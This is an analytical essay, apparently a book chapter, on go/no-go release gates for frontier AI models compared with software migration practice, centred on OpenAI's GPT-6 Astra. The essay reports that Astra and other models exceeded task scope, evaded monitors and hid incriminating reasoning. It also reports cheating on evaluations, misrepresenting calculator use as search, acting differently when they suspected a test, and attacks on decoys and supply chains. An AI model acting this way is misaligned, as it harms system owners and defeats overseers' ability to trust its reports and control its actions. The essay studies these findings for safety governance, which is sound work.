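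OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. So OpenAI built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

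OpenAI's security experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the official release. Adapting the attack to the official release took 12 more hours. On the operating system, Astra got from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

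Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and carried out zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A strict reading of the threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts described success against two. Irregular may also mean something stricter by "hardened" than OpenAI does. But OpenAI treats every test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since attackers may find better ways to use it. The Critical finding was reasonable on that principle, and if it was premature, the error was on the side of caution.

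The finding first affected OpenAI's internal work. In August the company paused activities with Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments and encrypted weights. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. OpenAI later wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks.

Some of the disruption came from the earlier Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its infrastructure. Certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra stayed paused longer. OpenAI restarted a large one on August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

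The safeguards had to guard against attackers using Astra and against Astra breaking into systems on its own initiative. To counter attackers, OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure is for the model alone, without the classifiers that check conversations for misuse or the stricter limits on accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

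OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning and behaviour to catch unauthorised actions, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring has become harder. Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI also warns that a harmful action can occur before the monitor intervenes. Its leadership nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch.

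It could do so partly because the public version lacked some functions. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. A small group of testers got these functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks and Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. A gate can therefore have more than two outcomes, including releasing a model with some functions withheld, as OpenAI did here.

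Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has met its own condition for developing a Critical model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes such controls only for High, and OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. OpenAI may count the new requirements it introduced in August as the Critical standard, but its announcements describe what it did for Astra without setting out a general standard that outsiders could apply to the next model.

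### The migration criteria, one by one

The table lists the wholesaler's criteria and the recovery targets, with an assessment of whether each would work in the gate for a model release.

| Migration criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests passed | Transfers | Customers still need the model to do ordinary work correctly. |
| Performance no worse than the old system | Transfers with changes | The rule holds for speed and accuracy. For dangerous abilities, an improvement is the problem. |
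| Data reconciled | Transfers with changes | There is no database to compare, but the released model and its safeguards should match what the testers examined. |
| Security approved | Transfers with changes | The review must also cover theft of the weights, and for the most capable models it has to come before internal use. |
| Support staffed | Transfers | The need is the same, although the team must include people who can investigate misuse and close jailbreaks. |
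| Rollback rehearsed | Transfers with changes | A developer can withdraw a hosted model but can't take back the help it has already given. |
| Business owner's signature | Transfers with changes | It still shows who is responsible, but the owner can't consent for people outside the company. |
| Recovery time objective | Transfers with changes | It works for outages. For misuse, the useful limit is how quickly the developer can block it. |
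| Recovery point objective | Fails | A backup can bring back lost orders. Nothing can return the victims of an attack to the moment before it. |
| Service level objective and error budget | Fails | Both still work for downtime, but nobody can agree to a monthly allowance of harm to strangers. |

A model release needs reconciliation because testers often examine something slightly different from the product. This step is easy to overlook because a release has no old database to compare with the new one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release versions of Astra and switched off the misuse classifiers to measure the model's abilities. That is the right way to measure abilities, but the classifiers still need their own test.

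The match also has to hold for every product surface. OpenAI doesn't monitor Astra for unauthorised actions in Chat Completions, one of its older programming interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. For some requests through the newer interface, the system can send an alert but can't pause the conversation. The criterion should list the surfaces and state what the monitor can do on each, because "monitoring in place" is too vague for a release like this.

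### When a better score makes the gate stricter

Nobody asks for extra safeguards when the wholesaler's orders save in one second instead of two, but Astra's high scores in cybersecurity led to requests for them. On September 22 OpenAI released two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it placed at High and could release with the safeguards it already had for GPT-5.6.

A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to want low scores on these tests, and the easiest way to get them is to put little effort into the testing. OpenAI's framework guards against this by requiring the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts any refusals as correct answers. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the 80% mark. With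 refusals counted as correct, it scored 90%. This method is cautious because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. In a migration, by contrast, counting error messages as successful orders would hide failures.

For each test, release managers should record whether a high score is good, bad or both, and what should happen as a result. A high score on a test of finding software flaws, for example, is both good and bad.

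OpenAI holds that crossing a threshold raises the requirements for release but doesn't forbid it, and that reducing risk doesn't generally mean reducing capability. Astra fits this description, since it launched publicly 27 days after the first warning. That speed could mean that the safeguards were nearly ready or that the standard was low, and outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI publishes only a summary of its Safeguards Report.

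### Harm to people outside the contract

The head of sales can accept 43.2 minutes of downtime because the sales department bears the loss. But if a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the harm falls on patients who have no contract with the developer, and the developer's customers have no right to accept that harm for them.

The arithmetic of error budgets doesn't apply to safeguards either. An error budget limits downtime to a known number of minutes. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of harmful requests still lets through 100 in every 100,000, and the damage depends on which 100. Most of the answers might be useless to the people who asked, but one could supply the missing step in an attack on a power grid.

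No safeguard is perfect, so developers accept some risk whenever they release a capable model. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks". Google requires risk to be at an "acceptable level", and Anthropic weighs risks against benefits. Each company in effect has an error budget for harm to outsiders, but the budget has no number and the outsiders haven't agreed to it.

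*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and words such as "severe" or "acceptable" often appeared in the thresholds without measurable conditions. The study predates the 2026 versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks, but Google still uses "acceptable" without a figure. OpenAI quantifies severe harm but not its likelihood.

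Google replies that the science is young, so its assessments will often be partly subjective, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, to balance safety with innovation. Google is right about the science, since any figure today for the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack through one model would be mostly guesswork. OpenAI adds that withholding a model also harms people, because defenders need it to find flaws before attackers do. Neither reply gives the people at risk any say. Anthropic comes closer when it writes that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation.

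All three companies also allow themselves to consider what their competitors have released. Google reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. A migration team could never excuse an outage by pointing to a competitor's, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards on these grounds only after confirming the rival's release and publicly announcing the change, and that it would remain more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report if such an argument plays a major role in a decision.

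### Thresholds that the developer can change

AI developers write their own thresholds and can rewrite them, and the people at risk have no veto. A migration team can also relax a criterion it is about to miss, but the business owner will notice and can refuse to sign off.

AI companies have made large changes to their safety policies. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic released four more versions by July, and the one in May revised a threshold, according to its list of updates. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, for which it had set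 a Critical threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the policy was always open to revision, and that earlier versions explicitly allowed for dropping key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the commitment to pause was weaker than many readers had assumed.

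OpenAI defended its revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying it focused more sharply on the risks that matter most and strengthened the requirements for safeguards. It argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems it raises needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society has to respond to some of these problems but thought OpenAI should still track the risk.

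Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to cover significant harm that is less than severe. Some tests also have to change because models become too capable for them. OpenAI retired one of its biology tests partly because early versions of Astra had inferred from a variable name that each question had only one right answer.

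The Astra case is evidence that a threshold can constrain the company that wrote it. OpenAI had published the wording of the Critical threshold more than a year earlier. It applied essentially the same wording to Astra and declared the threshold crossed, although this meant delays and a more limited product. The standard for sufficient safeguards is easier to relax, because OpenAI had never published one for Critical models.

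Migration teams use change control for changes to a plan, and a release manager can treat thresholds the same way. The team fixes the version of the criteria before testing starts, records any later change with its reason, and gets approval from someone who doesn't depend on the release date. Anthropic's policy includes part of this process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes a log of the changes.

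Stelling and colleagues note that a developer in California can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. These fines make ignoring a framework more expensive, but they could also encourage developers to write vaguer ones.

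## What tests and a small first wave can show

At a gate, a team has evidence from pre-release tests and from the wave already running. This evidence is useful for finding frequent faults. But the harms that safety frameworks are mainly written to prevent are rare, and many depend on people the developer has deliberately kept out of the first wave.

### Reading a canary

Suppose engineers send 5% of a web service's requests to a new version, the canary, and compare its error rate, response times and memory use with those of the old version. Both versions run at the same time on the same kind of traffic, so a network fault or a busy afternoon affects both. A difference between them probably comes from the new version.

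Engineers used to make this comparison by eye. Netflix (2015), which then ran more than 700 services, complained in its slides about "squishy" decisions such as "That metric looks wonky", which nobody could repeat or evaluate later. Kayenta, a tool modelled on Netflix's own, statistically analyses metrics the user chooses and combines the results into one score, according to SiliconANGLE (2018).

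The analysis needs enough requests to tell a real change from chance. Say the old version fails on 0.1% of requests, and the engineers want to know whether the new one fails on 0.2%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good (the 5% level), and they want an 80% chance of noticing if the rate really has doubled (80% power). The number of requests they need in each group is:

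(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the difference the engineers want to detect. At 50 requests a second, the canary receives 23,500 requests in about eight minutes.

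Rarer failures take much longer to compare, even when the rate doubles each time:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Requests in each group | Time at 50 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 8 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 13 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 235 million | 55 days |

A service with little traffic has the same difficulty detecting common failures. If the hypothetical wholesaler takes 500 orders a day and sends half of them through the cloud copy, it needs 94 days to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, so it is better off relying on functional tests and reconciliation.

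Watching many metrics also produces false alarms. If 20 independent metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Engineers can set a stricter threshold for each metric or use a combined score, although a good combined score can hide a metric that has worsened.

### Gandalf, Microsoft's rollout monitor

Microsoft's Azure cloud has plenty of traffic, but so many changes happen at once that engineers struggle to tell which one caused a fault. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to identify the cause. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its server clusters received several on the same day. Hardware and networks also failed for reasons unrelated to any rollout.

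Gandalf first groups error messages into fault types. It uses the previous 30 days of data to forecast how often each type should occur, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. Then it looks for a rollout that is the likely cause. It treats a fault as evidence against every component that engineers had already updated on that machine, and gives the most weight to updates made within the last hour. If the same fault was already occurring before an update, Gandalf treats that as evidence that the update isn't the cause. It also checks whether the fault is concentrated where engineers deployed the update.

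In the last step, a classifier weighs how many clusters, machines and customers the fault affects, and returns "go" or "no-go". Microsoft trained it on past rollouts and the responsible teams' feedback about them. A no-go stops the rollout automatically.

Most catastrophic faults in Azure appear within an hour of a rollout, but some take days, so Gandalf runs two analyses. The fast one covers the hour before and after each update and produces a decision in about five minutes. The slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours. Gandalf caught one network update that crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after installation.

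Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. It blocked 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached production, and 92.4% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Li and colleagues also report 100% recall, which normally means that a system caught every real fault. Here they mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf could have missed smaller faults.

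The Gandalf paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall for the services that manage Azure's infrastructure. Gandalf raised 39 alarms there, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 faults, a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The 99.8% figure fits a calculation that divides the 2 misses by all 1,200 or so rollouts, most of them harmless, and subtracts the result from 100%. Catching 37 of 39 faults is still a good result, but a release manager should check how recall was calculated before writing a recall figure into a gate.

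Gandalf missed one of those faults because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty component reported generic timeouts instead of a specific error. It could also identify the wrong update as the cause of a failure. In one case, an update deleted an important folder without any immediate effect. A later update failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf identified that update as the cause.

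Engineers sometimes made the opposite mistake and trusted Gandalf too little. One team dismissed a no-go as irrelevant to its update and had the release manager bypass it. Gandalf raised the same alarm at the next stage, and the team then found that its update had caused the problem.

All of these faults left some trace in Azure's data, even if a poor one. Misuse of a model may be recorded only as a successful request, so developers need misuse classifiers and human reviewers before they can count it. After a small first wave, the count of serious incidents will usually be zero.

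### How much a clean record proves

If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a first wave of 20 organisations each ran 10,000 tasks a day for 13 days, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview, they would run 2.6 million tasks in total. If none of those tasks caused serious harm, the rule would give an upper limit of about 1 in 870,000 for the rate of serious harm. At that limit, a billion public tasks a week would still cause about 1,150 seriously harmful events a week.

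The true number may well be zero, since 1,150 is only the highest number consistent with the evidence, but results from the wave can't show where in that range it falls. Lowering the bound to one event a week would require three billion clean tasks, which would take the 20 organisations 41 years.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harmful event. If the developer's monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2,300 a week. For harms that take months to surface, the share caught within 13 days could be close to zero.

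### Why partners can't stand in for attackers

The rule of three also requires the first wave to resemble later ones. This is a tolerable assumption for accidents, because an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file will probably do so at both a bank and a bakery, though perhaps not equally often.

The assumption fails for misuse. The developer chose its partners because they were unlikely to misuse the model, so a clean record suggests that the vetting worked but provides almost no evidence about what happens when criminals get access. Adding more partners of the same kind doesn't help, because they are also unlikely to misuse the model.

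Attackers also adapt, and someone who finds a working jailbreak can use it repeatedly and share it, whereas a software bug affects some fraction of requests whether or not anyone knows about it. Harmful answers can therefore go from almost none to thousands a day without any change to the model. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, announced an automated technique for finding jailbreaks that work widely, even against the best-defended systems, according to the institute's list of its work.

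A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore scores some tests of GPT-6 Astra over repeated attacks, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. The security company Gray Swan also tested repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

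Developers get better evidence about attackers from red-teaming, in which people or other models try to break the safeguards. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks, and it kept outside experts working on the problem during the preview. But red-teaming doesn't sample real attacks, so developers can't use it to estimate the number of attacks per week. If it finds nothing, they learn only that a jailbreak is hard to find with that amount of effort.

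### What a small wave measures well

A small wave is good at showing how often safeguards block legitimate work, because this happens fairly often and the people affected have good reason to report it. If the safeguards wrongly stop 1 task in 1,000, the 20 organisations in the example will hit 200 cases a day. The users can also explain what they were trying to do, which the developer can't always tell from a log.

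OpenAI designed the GPT-5.6 preview partly to get partners' feedback on its safeguards, so that it could reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. It warned partners that the safeguards might refuse or delay some legitimate requests, particularly in security work, where attack and defence can look alike at first.

A first wave can show how often safeguards will block later users only if it has the same safeguards. A partner with a less restricted model won't encounter some of the blocks that a paying customer would. The rate also depends on the kind of work, because a security firm will set off a cybersecurity classifier far more often than an accountant will. A developer that gives its first partners a special version could add a second group of ordinary customers to test the public version.

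A small first wave can also reveal faults in the safeguards early, such as a classifier that slows every answer, alerts that don't reach anyone who can act on them, or account checks that lock out the wrong people. OpenAI's own staff served as the first wave for Astra. The company gave the model to a restricted group, then made it more widely available internally as a coding agent. OpenAI reports that this experience shaped the safeguards for the public launch, including a monitoring system based on the internal one.

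Real users also do things that testers didn't plan for, and models respond in unexpected ways. With GPT-5.1, for example, OpenAI discovered "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Nobody is likely to write a test for that in advance. A first wave has a good chance of finding such behaviour if it is common, and a better chance if the partners do many different kinds of work.

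### Tests before release

Tests can measure dangerous abilities directly, before anyone misuses them. The results need careful interpretation, starting with whether the model had already seen the answers. OpenAI suspected this contamination when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a newer test to check.

A test can also become too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the latest models were beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's cyber tests, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reaching nearly 100%. OpenAI has retired two tests of prompt injection for this reason. A test this easy can show that a model is above some level, but not how far above, or whether the next model is more dangerous.

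Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined the effect of the token budget, which limits how much text a model may process and produce during a task. AISI estimates a model's cybersecurity time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the most capable models, this horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite needed at least 10 million tokens.

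A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying. AISI's simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A larger budget doesn't always help. On a health benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. But when a score is still rising at the end of the test, AISI treats it as a lower bound. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, who tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, also warn that a low score may reflect the test's setup.

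A gate should therefore require testers to state the budget and whether the score had levelled off. It should also set a date for retesting, because computing gets cheaper. An attack too expensive for most criminals at release may become affordable while the model is still on sale.

Some models cheat on tests, which makes their scores hard to interpret even when the budget is large enough. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

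METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR considers none of these figures robust. The problem extends beyond one model and one tester, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

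Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a customer who wants honest work. A gate for dangerous abilities also needs the higher score, which counts cheating as success, because a criminal doesn't care whether the model followed the rules. Neither score is conclusive, since finding a hidden answer and solving the task can require quite different skills.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR didn't change its conclusions because of that review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

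### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own past work into tests and real use. It correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the runs from conventional tests, and mislabelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests. It seemed to identify most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

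A good test result is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, though recognition doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 50.6% of samples. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way.

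The effect could also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked the software supply chain, for instance by trying to plant malicious code in an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake, and AISI didn't know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones.

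OpenAI tested a similar boundary and got a different result. It planted decoy systems near very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether models attacked the decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI's findings support that caution. A gate that relied on either test alone would be based on a misleading picture of Astra.

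METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks conventional pre-release tests can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Replaying old tasks on a new model

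Migration teams can avoid artificial tests with a parallel run, in which they give the same orders to the old system and the cloud copy and compare the invoices. They make sure the copy doesn't send its invoices to customers.

OpenAI has developed a similar method for models. It takes past conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. To test Astra, OpenAI ran it and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do damage, so another AI model simulated the responses of the tools Astra tried to use.

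Two models will rarely write the same code, so a difference between their outputs doesn't indicate a fault the way a difference between two invoices would. OpenAI instead had an automated monitor grade each response for misbehaviour, from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. Severity 4 covers actions that seem to be part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's wishes.

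Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). The gap is unlikely to be chance. In one of the flagged cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Milder flags also became less common overall, but Astra searched for login credentials more often than its predecessor, which a release manager who looked only at the total would have missed.

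Neither model received a flag at severity 4. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, or some 55 cases in a million tasks. This estimate also depends on the monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, so some of the improvement could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

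The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real response from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3.

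Williams and colleagues tested the method by forecasting the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT and comparing the forecasts with real use. They did the same retrospectively for earlier models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 responses but occurred at 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

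Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model took much less work than the simulation and was about as accurate overall, giving a better forecast for 9 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of those 11 categories. This supports using the simulation at a gate, because a release manager most needs to know about large changes.

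Replay can still miss rare harms. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and presents it as an addition to red-teaming. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

The old tasks also come from people who were using the old model. OpenAI's employees aren't representative of the public, let alone of attackers, and OpenAI cautions that the Astra results don't directly measure the safety of the public release. People also don't often ask a model for things they know it can't do, so past conversations contain few requests that only the new model could fulfil. Replay therefore tests a frontier model's new abilities least, even though they are the main reason for having a gate. A parallel run doesn't have this weakness, because the wholesaler will enter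 the same kinds of orders after the migration.

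## Deciding to go, hold or stop

Test results are rarely enough to decide a release, because some are good, some are bad and some are missing. Someone has to weigh them. Three such decisions are well documented. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, and OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Both companies later regretted their decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

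### The go/no-go meeting

In an AWS governance playbook, preparation for the go/no-go meeting takes four weeks. Twenty-eight days before the cutover, application owners commit to the date and learn that they must write test plans, which will later be used to check whether the move worked. Two weeks before the cutover, they confirm that the plans are ready and that they can attend. A week before, the team checks that the new infrastructure is ready and that every change request has been approved.

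The go/no-go meeting takes place 24 to 48 hours before the cutover. Everyone with a role in the wave goes through the same checklist, and every pre-migration task on it should be complete. The team can decide to leave out some applications and move the rest. If it holds anything back, it emails everyone affected to tell them what happens next.

The hypothetical wholesaler is about to move wave 5, which includes order entry. The database engineer reports that the cloud copy is four minutes behind, within the limit of 15. The security team has given its approval, and the support desk has handed over its rota. Staff have placed, changed and cancelled test orders, but stock control failed one of its tests that afternoon. Because stock control shares a database with the other applications, the team can't leave it behind and has to either fix the fault or hold nearly the whole wave.

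AWS's instructions for the meeting don't specify one person to make the decision or a deadline for calling off the cutover. A team should add both. The head of sales already has to sign off wave 5 and is a better person to decide than the migration manager, who has a schedule to keep.

The rehearsal shows how long it takes to go back to the old system, and the team uses that to set the latest time for calling off the move. Suppose order entry stops at 8 pm on Saturday and has to work again by 6 am on Monday. Going back takes five hours, checking the old system takes two, and the team wants three hours to spare. It therefore has to call off the move if the new system isn't working by 8 pm on Sunday. It's much easier to agree to this deadline on Friday than on Sunday evening, when an engineer may be sure that a fix is only 20 minutes away.

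AWS also recommends a decision log that records each decision, who made it and when, how it affects the project, and which alternatives the team considered. The alternatives are easy to leave out, but if wave 5 fails, the wholesaler will want to know whether anyone proposed waiting a week and why the others disagreed.

### What research on approval boards found

Many companies also require approval from outside the team, often from a change advisory board of managers who review proposed changes to live systems. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a long-running research programme now at Google, has studied whether this helps.

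*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) draws on more than 23,000 survey responses from people at over 2,000 organisations, collected between 2014 and 2017. Respondents said whether an outside manager or board had to approve every change, whether only high-risk changes needed approval, whether colleagues reviewed each other's changes, or whether they had no approval process. They also estimated how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of their changes failed.

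Teams that needed outside approval were slower on all three measures of speed, and their changes failed about as often as everyone else's. The book concludes that approval by an outside body is worse than no approval process. Teams with peer review or no approval process did best, while requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with performance.

DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps* report, based on about 1,000 respondents, found that teams with a heavyweight approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

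Some of the result about speed follows from how delivery time is measured, since it includes any time spent waiting for a board. The result about failures is more informative, but it's a correlation among people's own estimates. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and their contacts, so the sample doesn't represent all software teams. Companies may also set up boards for their most fragile systems. If a board cut the failure rate of those systems from very high to average, a survey taken at one moment would make the board look useless.

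Most of these changes were also small, frequent and easy to undo. A board reviewing 40 code changes in one meeting can't know much about each of them, but each author has a colleague who knows the change well. Frontier releases and large migrations are rare enough for reviewers to study properly. DORA also counts only failures that degrade a service, so its surveys can't show whether outside approval reduces misuse. Their narrower lesson for a release manager is that an extra signature doesn't make a release safer unless the person signing has evidence that the team lacked or ignored.

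### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is the clearest of the three companies' documents on who decides. It gives the go/no-go decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which that person can reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could also delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

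Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement together, and staff could report breaches anonymously. The 2026 version relies more on the company's periodic Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some of those reports, and it has some leverage when it objects because it can also elect a majority of Anthropic's directors.

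Google DeepMind has named several internal councils that may review its response when a model reaches an alert threshold, but outsiders can't tell from this which council makes the final decision or whether one member could stop a release.

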